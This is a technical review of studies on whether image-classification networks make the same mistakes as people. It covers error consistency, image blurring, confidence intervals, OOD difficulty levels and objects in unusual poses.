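Blurring reduced OpenCLIP's consistency gap from 0.15 to 0.06. This is one of the cleanest comparisons in the field, because the network, its training and the human answers all stayed the same. Stronger blur kept raising the shape bias, but error consistency peaked at a blur width of 2.5 pixels and then fell. (The width is the standard deviation of the Gaussian.)

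Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. Matching human accuracy isn't enough, though. The original CLIP and the ViT-L trained only on ImageNet were almost exactly as accurate without any blur, but had kappas of only 0.28 and 0.22.

The other models provide further evidence. Blurring or shrinking the images raised error consistency for almost all the models tested, including older ones such as ResNet-101, which was only 58% accurate on the original images. If blur made ResNet-101 less accurate, as it did OpenCLIP, it moved the model's accuracy further from people's. The gains appeared for every kind of distortion in the benchmark. Removing coarse patterns instead of fine ones gave low error consistency, but accuracy fell too far for this to be a fair test of which patterns matter.

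Wolff and colleagues concluded that Imagen's low resolution was enough to explain its human-like behaviour. They showed that a discriminative model can beat Imagen's error consistency when given equally coarse images. They didn't run Imagen on more detailed images, which would have been the most direct test of why Imagen itself did well.

The other two generative models, Stable Diffusion and Parti, had shape biases above 90% with much larger images, so shrinking the images can't fully explain generative models' strong shape bias. But their error consistency was only 0.26 and 0.23, below the 0.28 that CLIP reached with 80 templates. Only the model with tiny images stood out on error consistency, as one would expect if the loss of detail was responsible. A generative objective may well strengthen shape bias, but there is little evidence that it makes mistakes more human-like across the benchmark.

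### How much detail people see in 200 milliseconds

Wolff and colleagues think that blurring makes a network's mistakes more human-like because people don't receive all the detail in an image. A network receives every pixel, but in people the eye's lens and other optics blur the light, the retina has a limited number of light-sensitive cells, and the first stages of neural processing weaken some patterns more than others.

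Vision scientists measure this loss with striped patterns. They find the lowest contrast at which a person can detect the stripes and define contrast sensitivity as 1 divided by that value, so a person who needs a contrast of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function gives the sensitivity for each stripe width. When people can look for as long as they like, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When a pattern appears only briefly, the peak moves towards broader stripes, and the visual system acts more like a low-pass filter.

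A Gaussian blur has a similar effect. If its width is σ pixels, stripes that repeat every *P* pixels keep this fraction of their contrast:

e^(−2π²σ² / *P*²)

At the best width for OpenCLIP, 2.5 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 73% of their contrast, those that repeat every 10 pixels keep 29%, and those that repeat every 5 pixels keep less than 1%.

The researchers took a formula for human contrast sensitivity that Donald Kelly published in 1979 and adapted it to an image that appears suddenly for 200 milliseconds. The Gaussian blur that came closest to the human curve also had a width of about 2.5 pixels. This calculation gives most weight to coarse patterns, which carry most of the contrast in natural images, so it is a weak test of how well the two curves agree for fine detail. However, the result held up when the researchers varied the weighting.

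They also filtered the images with the human curve itself, which gave OpenCLIP an error consistency of 0.365, practically the same as the best blur. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the matching widths, because the human curve came from separate measurements made decades earlier, while they had found the best blur by trying different widths on the benchmark.

The human answers for line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images come from the study by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, who reported showing each image for 300 milliseconds. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reused the answers but gave the time as 200 milliseconds. The calculation for 200 milliseconds may therefore not fit these three sets exactly.

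### A filter fitted to the human answers

Wolff and colleagues also had a program learn a filter, rather than assuming that blur was the best one. The program could strengthen or weaken each wave pattern in the image separately. It adjusted the filter until OpenCLIP's right and wrong answers matched, as closely as possible, an ideal set that the researchers had worked out from the human answers. The learned filter mostly kept coarse patterns and removed fine ones, and it raised error consistency to 0.38.

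This figure probably overstates how well the filter would do on new images. The researchers fitted its 12,544 adjustable values to all of the benchmark's images, fewer than 12,000, and held none back for testing. They limited overfitting by smoothing the filter and penalising large values, but some of the filter's irregularities may still come from overfitting. The filter's lead over the simple blur, 0.38 compared with 0.37, is too small to matter under these conditions.

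The learned filter is also weaker evidence against fine detail than it appears, because the penalty pushes every value towards zero unless keeping it helps. The filter would therefore remove patterns that made no difference to the network's answers as well as harmful ones.

### Training on blurred images

Newborns see only coarse patterns, and their vision sharpens over time. Several research groups have therefore trained networks on blurred images, sometimes gradually reducing the blur. According to Wolff and colleagues, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong (2024) found that training with blur made a network's mistakes slightly more human-like, but error consistency stayed well below 0.2. Zejin Lu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a "developmental visual diet" modelled on how human vision matures, and the networks' shape bias was competitive on the benchmark.

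Blurring only the test images gave OpenCLIP a much larger gain than Jang and Tong reported, plausibly because a network trained on blurred images learns to cope with them, so blur no longer makes it fail where people fail. A filter applied only at test time removes detail without giving the network a chance to adapt. Retraining can also take more compute to reach about the same shape bias. A standard ResNet-101 reached 80% when Wolff and colleagues blurred its test images, slightly more than the 78% that Jaini and colleagues got by training and testing a ResNet-50 with noise.

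Still, the two approaches haven't been compared fairly. Jang and Tong's standard networks scored even lower than their blur-trained ones, so their baseline was already well below OpenCLIP's 0.28. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same network, one with blur and one without, and test both on the original and the blurred images.

Researchers can also change what a network's early layers pass on. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) did this with AlexNet in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*. Normally, all the layers of a network adjust together to improve its final answer, but here the first two learned separately and without labels, by matching altered copies of small patches from the same photograph. The second layer's patches were twice as wide as the first layer's and more strongly altered, because the second layer can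 handle more complex patterns. The researchers then fixed these two layers and trained the rest on ImageNet labels in the usual way.

The resulting network was significantly better aligned with human behaviour than versions of AlexNet with standard, self-supervised or adversarial training. All of them had the same basic design and learned from ImageNet, so the difference probably comes from how the early layers learned. However, AlexNet is a weak starting point, and the improvement may not carry over to a model such as OpenCLIP.

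## How far can the measured differences be trusted?

There is strong statistical evidence that people's mistakes match other people's better than they match networks', but the evidence for many of the differences between networks is weak. Klein and colleagues reached both conclusions by calculating confidence intervals for scores that had mostly been reported as single numbers. Even without sampling error, kappa would be hard to interpret, because it also depends on how accurate the two observers are and how often people contradict themselves when they see the same image twice.

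### How uncertain a single score is

A different selection of equally difficult images would give a somewhat different kappa. To estimate how different, Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard method that treats the images in the test as a stand-in for all the images the researchers might have chosen:

1. Draw images at random from the test until there are as many as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images then appear several times and others not at all.
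2. Calculate kappa from the two observers' right and wrong answers on the drawn images.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the worked example, the person got 80 of 100 images right, the network got 60 right, and kappa was 0.36. The 95% interval for kappa would run from roughly 0.19 to 0.54, so the true value could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the measured value.

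The width of the interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. For two observers who are both 75% accurate and have a true kappa of 0.5, the interval is about 0.31 wide with 160 images, 0.20 with 400 and 0.12 with 1,000. Klein and colleagues also found a width of about 0.2 at 400 trials in their simulations, and they point out that this is roughly the size of the whole difference between people and networks on the 2021 benchmark. The intervals are this wide partly because most images are uninformative. The two observers above would both be right on about 66% of the images, which leaves only 137 of the 400 on which at least one of them fails.

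Intervals are even wider for observers who are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and the bootstrap also tends to underestimate kappa for them. If an observer makes only two or three mistakes, some bootstrap samples will contain none of them. Kappa is 0 in those samples, whatever the other observer did, which lowers the bootstrap estimates.

Researchers can also test whether a kappa differs from 0. Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of unrelated observers with about the same accuracies as the real pair, and count how often the simulated kappa is at least as far from 0 as the real one. They vary the simulated accuracies a little because the real ones are estimates. In the worked example, unrelated observers would have a kappa between about −0.17 and 0.17 in 95% of experiments, so a kappa of 0.36 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This test can't show whether one network is more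 human-like than another, because both networks' kappas may differ from 0 without differing from each other.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had already simulated this chance range in 2020, using 100,000 experiments with 160 images each. They didn't use Cohen's formula for the interval because statisticians had shown it to be wrong, though many publications still relied on it.

### Which differences survive

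Klein and colleagues resampled the trials in the model-vs-human benchmark and repeated the whole calculation up to the final score. The final averages varied much less than the scores for single levels. People were clearly more consistent with each other than any of the 52 networks was with people, so the main finding of 2021 still holds.

The ranking of the networks is less secure. Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, including that of CLIP, which came first, 0.03 ahead of a BiT-M network. The researchers also compared the original ranking with the ranking from each of 10,000 resamples. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are, was 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 94% of the pairs kept their order. (The paper gives this figure as 88%, which doesn't fit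 its own definition of tau.) With 52 networks there are 1,326 pairs, so about 80 would swap in a typical resample, presumably mostly pairs of networks with nearly equal scores.

Two networks can also really differ even when their intervals overlap. Both classify the same images and are compared with the same human answers, so some of the sampling error affects both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Bootstrapping the difference would be a more sensitive test, and it might detect differences between some networks with neighbouring scores. But resampling the trials doesn't show how much the scores would change with four different people.

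Scores for single image sets are less certain than the average. On phase noise, for example, the intervals were quite wide. The ranking of the networks also varies among the 17 sets. The rankings from every pair of sets were significantly correlated, but only some of the correlations were high.

Brain-Score also measures error consistency with the same human data. It doesn't store the networks' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues couldn't resample them. Instead, they simulated answers that would produce the published scores and calculated intervals from those. To do this, they had to guess each network's accuracy from the range its score allowed. A CLIP model again came first among the 30 best, but any of the top ten could have been second.

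A network's scores on the two benchmarks don't match either. Wolff and colleagues explain that Brain-Score surrounds the benchmark's images with grey, so the network receives a smaller picture, which can change its score much as blurring does.

### What a kappa of 0.36 means

Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more concrete meaning. They imagine a network that, for each image, copies the person's result with a fixed probability *c*, meaning that it is right only if the person was. On the remaining images, its success is independent of the person's. Real networks don't see the human answers, so the model describes only how much two sets of results have in common, not how they came about.

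If the two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals *c*. They always agree on the copied images, and on the others they agree as often as chance predicts, so

observed agreement = *c* + (1 − *c*) × expected agreement

If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies a randomly chosen fraction *c* of the other's results and is independent on the rest, their expected kappa is *c*. Two equally accurate observers with a kappa of 0.3 therefore agree as much as if one had copied 30% of the other's results.

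When the accuracies differ, kappa is *c* multiplied by a correction factor. For a person with accuracy *q* and a network with accuracy *p*, the factor is

*f* = 2*q*(1 − *q*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

In the worked example, *f* is 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.73. Dividing the kappa of 0.36 by 0.73 gives 0.5, so the network's results look as if it had copied half of the person's. Counting the failures confirms this. On the 50 copied images, the network would get 40 right and 10 wrong. To reach 60 right in total, it would have to get 20 of the other 50 right and fail on 30, or 60%. The person fails on ten of those 50, and the network would share six of these failures. With the ten copied failures, that makes 16 shared failures, as in the example.

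The factor is below 1 whenever the network is less accurate than a person who is right more than half the time. It rises above 1 if the network is more accurate, but the network can then copy fewer of the person's results, because copying brings in the person's mistakes. On 100 images, a person who is 80% accurate makes 20 mistakes and a network that is 90% accurate makes 10, so the network can copy at most half of the person's results, which would include 10 of the person's mistakes.

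The share of results copied at a given kappa also depends on which one copies the other. If the person in the worked example had copied the network, the same kappa of 0.36 would correspond to copying only a third of its results. The formula therefore doesn't measure how much processing the two share, but it does show how much of a change in kappa could come from accuracy alone.

### Could accuracy explain the split between image sets?

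Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found improvement on five image sets in 2021 but none on twelve others. This split could have arisen partly because the accuracies of people and networks moved closer together on the five sets and further apart on the twelve.

The table shows hypothetical results for a person who is 75% accurate. In the middle column, copying stays fixed at 20%, so only the network's accuracy changes.

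| Network's accuracy | Kappa if it copies 20% of the person's results | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 45% | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

As accuracy rises from 30% to 75%, error consistency (kappa) rises from 0.13 to 0.20, even though the network copies people no more than before. Higher accuracy alone therefore probably explains some of the improvement on the five sets. But this effect is too small to explain the best result on sketches, where error consistency came close to the human level, because a network has to share many more of people's mistakes to reach that level.

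For the twelve sets, the highest possible kappa in the table is still 0.50 at 90% accuracy, far above what the networks typically scored, so the limit alone didn't keep their scores low. With a fixed amount of copying, kappa would have continued to rise, so the networks' results must have become less like people's in this sense. That could happen without any change of strategy, because a network that starts to correctly name images that people get wrong shares fewer mistakes with them, whatever the reason.

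One way to test whether accuracy affects the scores would be to compare people and networks only where they are about equally accurate. Klein and colleagues considered leaving out the distortion levels where accuracy differed greatly, but each network would then be scored on a different set of levels, and the scores would no longer be comparable. Comparing networks with the same overall accuracy, such as CLIP and the ViT-L trained only on ImageNet, partly solves this problem. Accuracy can't explain CLIP's higher score unless the two networks' accuracies differ a lot on individual sets.

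Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reanalysed the answers to line drawings and found low kappas wherever two observers differed greatly in accuracy. They also derived a limit that depends only on the size of the difference, *d*:

kappa ≤ (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²)

For people and ResNet-50 on line drawings, *d* is 0.73, which gives the same limit of about 0.05 as their exact accuracies do. Qian and colleagues suggest that networks trained on very large collections may look more human-like partly because they are more accurate on unusual images, and so closer to people's accuracy. Higher accuracy can't be the full explanation, since the SWSL version of ResNet-50 gained a lot of accuracy but almost no error consistency.

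One alternative measure compares internal activity instead of right and wrong answers. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, it scores every image by how strongly it shows the pattern of activity that best separates the two. The scores are then correlated between two observers. With recordings from the visual areas of two macaque monkeys, the correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation with the monkeys was lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, and averaged 0.24 for 13 networks trained on more data. These results cast some doubt on the benefit of larger training sets, but they come from two animals looking at computer-generated scenes, so they don't overturn the human results on distorted images.

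Qian and colleagues found another possible distortion in the scores between networks. On line drawings, the usual way of converting 1,000 class probabilities into 16 categories made networks strongly prefer certain answers. Networks with the same preference fail on the same images, which raises their kappa with each other. When the researchers instead trained a new classifier on the networks' internal activity, the networks no longer looked so alike. The conversion may therefore explain part of the strong agreement between CNNs found in 2020.

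### The highest score a network could reach

A perfect kappa of 1 is impossible on the benchmark, because the people disagree with each other and no network can match all of them. Wolff and colleagues calculated how high the score could go. For each level of distortion, they looked for the pattern of right and wrong answers with the highest average kappa with the people tested. If the number of right answers is fixed, the best pattern is to be right on the images that most people got right, with a small adjustment for each person's accuracy. The researchers tried every possible number of right answers, kept the best, and averaged over the 46 levels and 17 image sets in the usual way. (They report that a language model, GPT-5 Pro, derived the formula for choosing the images and that they checked it.)

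The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, and a network would need 67% accuracy to reach it, slightly below people's 72%. The researchers also calculated the highest error consistency possible at higher accuracies. These values form the accuracy-consistency frontier, a curve that falls smoothly towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Among the OpenCLIP models they tested, those with the highest error consistency tended to be about as accurate as people.

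It may seem odd that a network could agree with people better than they agree with each other, since the human average is only 0.43. Suppose three people classify 100 images. Ten images are too hard for all of them, and each person also fails on ten others that the other two get right. Any two of them share ten of their 20 mistakes, which gives a kappa of 0.375. A network that fails only on the ten hard images has a kappa of 0.62 with every one of them, because it shares their common mistakes and adds none of its own. (Wolff and colleagues illustrate the point with one person who is always right and another who is always wrong. A network that is right half the time would have higher raw agreement with both, but its kappa with each would still be 0.)

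OpenCLIP's score of 0.37 on blurred images is therefore close to the human average but 0.30 below the maximum of 0.674. Even a network that had captured everything people really have in common would probably score a little below that maximum, because Wolff and colleagues chose the ideal answers after seeing the human answers. Most sets had only four people, so some shared mistakes are coincidences that no network could predict.

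The frontier also means that a ranking by error consistency penalises very accurate networks. Klein and colleagues warn that such a network may seem less human-like because it is more accurate, even if it doesn't work differently. Wolff and colleagues consider the trade-off more fundamental. They expect a machine with superhuman accuracy to behave differently from people because it uses features that people don't. Their argument is strongest if people fail because they can't see or use some feature. If people fail because of a lapse of attention, a network could do better just by avoiding such lapses.

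### Noise in people's answers

A typical deep network gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, but people often don't. Alvarez and Konkle (*Decision-margin consistency*, 2024) repeated the line-drawing experiment online and showed each image twice. The 45 participants saw each drawing for 50 milliseconds and were right 80% of the time. The average kappa between a person's first and second answers was only 0.54. Between two people it was 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 in the original laboratory data.

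Much of the disagreement between people is therefore noise in their answers rather than a difference in how they see. Alvarez and Konkle attribute up to 69% of the variation in single answers to noise, because the correlation between first and second answers was 0.55 and its square is about 0.31. In classical test theory, however, the correlation itself is the stable share of the variation, which would put the noise at 45%. Either way, a single answer doesn't reliably show how hard an image is for someone.

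Noise affects a comparison between two people more than one between a person and a network, because both people's answers are noisy. With a correlation of 0.55 between repeated answers, noise would shrink the correlation between two people to 55% of its true value, but the correlation between a person and a noise-free network only to about 74%. A network that resembled people as closely as they resemble each other should therefore score higher than they do. The usual human reference level is too low, which makes the consistency gap look smaller than it is.

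To reduce this problem, Alvarez and Konkle compare how difficult each image is for different observers. For a network, they calculate a "decision margin" by subtracting its highest output for a wrong category from its output for the right one and dividing by √2. If the outputs are 7 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" on a picture of a cat, the margin is 1.41, and if they are swapped, it is −1.41. They can't measure people's margins directly, so they use the share of people who named the image correctly. Decision-margin consistency is the correlation between two observers' values across all images.

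The human reference level comes from dividing the participants into two halves, calculating every image's difficulty separately for each half, and correlating the results. Half the people give a noisier estimate than all of them would, so a standard formula corrects the correlation *r* between the halves to 2*r* / (1 + *r*), which turns 0.80 into 0.89, for example. The result is averaged over all possible ways of dividing the group.

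They applied the measure to the 2020 human answers for cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. Agreement between people rose so much that it exceeded agreement between networks, which had been higher under error consistency. Agreement between people and networks rose only slightly, so the gap between people and networks was at least as large as before. Error consistency had understated how alike people are, which hid some of their difference from networks.

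The exact size of the larger gap is uncertain. The human value is a percentage and can't exceed 100%, whereas a network's margin has no upper limit. Because an ordinary correlation measures how closely values follow a straight line, this mismatch alone could lower the agreement between people and networks without affecting the agreement between two groups of people. The measure also compares networks with an average person, who may not behave like any real one. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is for CLIP or for a network that receives blurred images.

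### Designing a conclusive experiment

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, a compromise between narrow confidence intervals and what people can manage. With 1,000 trials, the interval for a single pair of observers is still about 0.12 wide, four times CLIP's lead over the next network in 2021. That many trials are enough to detect a large difference between people and a network, but separating two similar networks would require more images, or averages over many people and conditions as in the benchmark.

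The paper also recommends choosing images on which observers are about 75% accurate, and never more than 90%. An accuracy of 75% keeps participants motivated and still leaves enough mistakes to compare. Elsewhere, the paper recommends that people be right exactly half the time. Kappa is easiest to interpret at that accuracy, because the correction factor is 1 and kappa equals the share of copied results whatever the network's accuracy.

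Alvarez and Konkle recommend showing every image at least twice to measure how consistent each person is. With 1,000 images and the benchmark's 2.2 seconds per trial, two showings would take about 73 minutes per person, without breaks. Measuring the difficulty of each image for one individual would take far longer. If someone's true success rate on an image is 75%, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 300 showings, and by then the person may well have learned the image.

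Averaging over different people is more practical. In simulations by Alvarez and Konkle, 20 to 40 participants were enough for the estimated difficulties to correlate above 0.9 with the true ones. Most of the benchmark's image sets were tested on only four people. For benchmarks that rank networks, Klein and colleagues ask researchers to publish a confidence interval for every score and to report how often the ranking changes when they resample the data.

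## Does the result hold for other images, viewing times and observers?

People and networks also make different mistakes on newer distortions and on objects in unusual poses, and children's mistakes differ from networks' too. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be specific to the 17 image sets in the model-vs-human benchmark or to the students who took part. Whether people or networks are more accurate varies much more from test to test. The best networks beat people on several new distortions, but people with unlimited time beat most networks on unusual poses.

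### Distortions that networks already know

Blur and noise were unfamiliar to a network that had seen only ImageNet's clean photographs, but the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* reports that examples of noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage were easy to find in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. These distortions are similar to those in ImageNet-C, a set of distorted ImageNet photographs from 2019 that became the standard test of robustness. The paper also cites evidence that LAION-400M overlaps with test sets defined by a visual style, so sketches are probably familiar too.

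This matters for the 2021 results on sketches, where CLIP's mistakes agreed with people's much better than a standard CNN's did. CLIP learned from a different web collection, but it had probably seen many sketches. People have too, which arguably makes the comparison fairer.

Familiar distortions can still be useful for comparing mistakes. They become a problem when networks get nearly everything right, or when researchers treat high accuracy as proof that a network can handle unexpected images.

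The LAION-C images use six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five strengths. Two checks suggest that these images are less familiar to networks than those in ImageNet-C. First, networks' accuracy had levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C, although images can be hard without being unfamiliar. Second, the difference between a CLIP network's responses to the test images and to the LAION training images was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

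### People and networks on LAION-C

Nineteen students each classified 600 images into 16 categories. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the 2021 benchmark, and then had two seconds to answer. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so about six students saw each one. The table compares the students with the best of 18 models for each distortion, averaged over the five strengths.

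| Distortion | Change to the image | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with pictures of a similar colour | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent lines | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53% | 63% | 99% |
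| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other photographs | 29% | 36% | 53% |

Across all six distortions, the average person scored 47% and the best network, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. A ResNet-50 scored 20%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general multimodal models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, scored 54% and 50%.

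The networks' biggest advantages were on the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object. The researchers suspect that some networks name it from the background that remains visible, which would be the kind of shortcut that OOD tests should expose. GPT-4o and Gemini often named something shown on the stickers instead.

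The error consistency results are harder to interpret than the accuracies. The paper reports error consistency between people and networks as 0.15 to 0.45 in the plot caption but 0 to 0.4 in the main text. The researchers conclude that newer networks are more accurate but not more human-like, because earlier networks had similar scores on other images.

That conclusion may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. Only one person classified each image, so we can't measure agreement between people and compare it with the networks' scores. A network's score of 0.45 on these images doesn't mean that it has reached the human level, which was 0.43 on the 2021 benchmark.

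The paper also describes a single kappa for each network, calculated from the whole list of human answers. If that list mixes weak and strong distortions, some of the agreement comes from strong distortions being harder for everyone. Unequal accuracy, however, limits how high kappa can be. On the checkerboard images, a network with 99% accuracy can't have a kappa above about 0.03 with a person who gets 53% right. The LAION-C results are therefore little evidence about whether the consistency gap has narrowed.

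### Grading images by how hard people find them

Xu and colleagues grade distortions by how much they lower people's accuracy, so they don't have to define a training set for people. They compared people's accuracy at each strength of distortion with accuracy on undistorted images, using 14 of the benchmark's 17 image sets. Their list of conditions doesn't include silhouettes, line drawings or cue-conflict images, three of the five sets on which networks' mistakes had become more human-like by 2021.

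They first convert each person's accuracy *a* into a logit:

logit(*a*) = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

This stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies bunch together. A drop from 95% to 90% changes the logit by 0.75, while a drop from 55% to 50% changes it by only 0.20. They then calculate Glass's delta, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

delta = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

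On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. If a distortion lowers everyone's accuracy to 70%, the mean logit becomes 0.85 and delta is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or −4.6. At 50% accuracy, delta is −7.6, and at the guessing rate of 6.25% it is −17.3.

The standard deviation comes only from the undistorted images, so every distortion is measured on the same scale. If the formula also used the spread under distortion, a condition where people differed greatly would look milder than it was.

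This makes it possible to match distortions that look nothing alike. For example, Eidolon I scrambling at strength 8, a filter that keeps only fine detail, and a blur of width 5 were similarly difficult. People's accuracy also didn't differ reliably from normal on some supposedly unusual images: sketches, photographs turned by 90 or 270 degrees, and some very mild distortions.

Individual positions on the scale are imprecise because most conditions were tested with only four people. In Eidolon I, for example, strength 1 differed reliably from normal, but the greater strengths 2 and 4 did not.

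To group the conditions, the researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves gave the best balance between fitting the data and keeping the model simple, and they correspond to four levels of difficulty:

- reference, where people do about as well as on undistorted images;
- near-OOD, where the images are moderately difficult;
- far-OOD, where they are very difficult;
- extreme-OOD, where people are guessing.

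The far-OOD group is the least clearly defined, probably because the benchmark has few conditions in that range.

### Why to leave out images that people can only guess

The extreme-OOD group consists of the 11 conditions in which people's accuracy was not reliably above chance, so their mistakes there may be guesses, which reveal almost nothing about their strategies. These conditions include 1% contrast, the strongest blur, the strongest noise, and three of the eight strengths of Eidolon II.

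Including such conditions would also distort the scores. Suppose that at five of a distortion's eight strengths, people have a kappa of 0.50 with each other and 0.30 with a network, and that both values fall to 0 at the other three. The average over all eight is about 0.31 between people and 0.19 between people and the network. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.125, even though the network is no more human-like.

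Dividing by the human level doesn't solve this, because the ratio is unstable when people barely agree.

A network might still recognise some images that people can't make out at all. That is a real difference in ability, but the network's accuracy already reflects it.

Xu and colleagues use a more lenient test than the benchmark's cut-off of 20% accuracy. With 640 human answers in a typical condition, an accuracy of about 8% counts as better than guessing, so some conditions with mostly guessed answers remain in the far-OOD group. For example, they keep the 3% contrast condition, which the benchmark excludes.

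### Rankings at moderate and high difficulty

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models: 13 CNNs, nine vision-language models, and nine they call vision transformers. For each condition, they averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people. Misclassification agreement compares the wrong labels on images that both got wrong. They then divided this average by the same average between two people. If a model scored 0.30 and 0.20 with people, and people scored 0.50 and 0.30 with each other, the model's ratio would be 0.25 / 0.40, or about 63%.

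On moderately difficult images, vision-language models and CNNs ranked significantly higher than vision transformers. On very difficult images, vision-language models and vision transformers ranked about the same, and both ranked significantly higher than CNNs. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order, almost certainly by mistake, since the results, statistical tests and discussion all agree with the abstract.

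The CNNs' ranking changed because their error consistency with people fell steeply, to close to 0 under heavy blur or noise. The vision transformers were weaker on moderately difficult images, where they were often very accurate but made unusual mistakes. This reversal in ranking may help explain why ImageNet-trained transformers had only a tiny advantage over the best CNNs in the averaged 2021 scores.

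Under heavy blur, the vision-language models' error consistency with people was unusually high. BLIP, which learned partly from model-generated captions, was especially stable across the two levels. In contrast, CLIP models that process images with a CNN were more human-like on moderately difficult images than on very difficult ones, much like ordinary CNNs.

All the CNNs and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, so the training photographs can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. The vision-language models were trained on different data and far more of it, so their lead doesn't show that text was responsible. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is a CNN.

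The significance tests probably exaggerate the certainty as well. They treat each model as a separate case, but 12 of the 13 CNNs come from three families: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. The researchers found that CNNs from the same family resembled people in particularly similar ways.

No model came close to the human level on the two measures combined. Vision-language models seem to have narrowed the gap more than other networks, but the ranking compares types of model rather than older and newer versions, so it doesn't show that the gap is still narrowing.

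### Objects in unusual poses

Most of the benchmark's distortions alter a flat picture. Turning the object itself can instead hide the parts that usually identify it. For example, a violin seen from one end doesn't show its familiar outline.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used 3D computer models of 51 kinds of objects with no background. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random orientations, then selected the test images using Noisy Student, which had been very accurate in the 2021 tests. The final set had 51 upright views, 51 unusual views that Noisy Student named correctly, and 45 unusual views that it got wrong.

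For each image, people and models chose between the right label and a plausible wrong one taken from Noisy Student's answers, so guessing was right half the time. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask of flickering coloured noise. Everyone then saw the same images again without a time limit.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
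|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90% | 70% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98% | 88% |
| People, no time limit | 98% | 99% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 98% |

The five vision networks included CNNs and transformers, and one was trained on 3.6 billion images. Even that network's accuracy fell from 100% on upright objects to 70% on unusual poses. The networks scored nearly perfectly on upright objects, which shows that the use of artificial images didn't cause the drop.

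Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people who had unlimited time, but the 3D models were available online, so Gemini may have seen them in training. We can also learn almost nothing about its mistakes from this result, because 98% accuracy on 96 images means only about two errors.

The unusual views that Noisy Student got wrong were also harder for the other five networks, which averaged 54% on them and 80% on the views that it named correctly. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups of images, even when they had little time.

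### Whether a shorter glance makes people more like networks

If feedforward networks are good models of the first sweep of signals through the human visual system, people's mistakes should be most like the networks' when a mask interrupts processing very early. At 40 milliseconds, people and the five networks had similar accuracies on unusual poses (70% and 67%). This makes it a good test, because accuracies this close would allow a kappa of up to 0.94.

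Ollikka and colleagues calculated error consistency for the 40-millisecond group. Each person had seen only a third of the images, so the researchers combined the answers of three people to make each complete set, for a total of four sets. The networks' mistakes were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's. Very brief viewing lowered people's accuracy to the networks' level, but their pattern of mistakes still differed from the networks'.

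The choice of images slightly increased the agreement between networks, because the researchers mixed views that were easy for a network with views that were hard. With accuracies of 80% on the easy views and 54% on the hard ones, the mix alone would give two otherwise unrelated networks a kappa of about 0.08. The test also treats every pair as independent, although all the pairs come from the same five networks and four sets of human answers.

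The experiment is less informative about whether people agree more with each other than with networks. The researchers describe people's mistakes as less predictable than the networks', but with only two labels, much of that unpredictability could come from guessing. If people either recognised an object or guessed, 70% accuracy means they recognised about 40% of the objects and guessed on the other 60%. Two people who recognised exactly the same objects would then have an average kappa of only about 0.28.

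Longer viewing helps people with unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people may need the time to accumulate enough visual evidence, or for signals to return from later visual areas to earlier ones. According to the studies they cite, processing is mainly feedforward for about the first 80 milliseconds. People may also move their eyes to inspect different parts of the object, but this takes too long to explain the improvement from 40 to 150 milliseconds.

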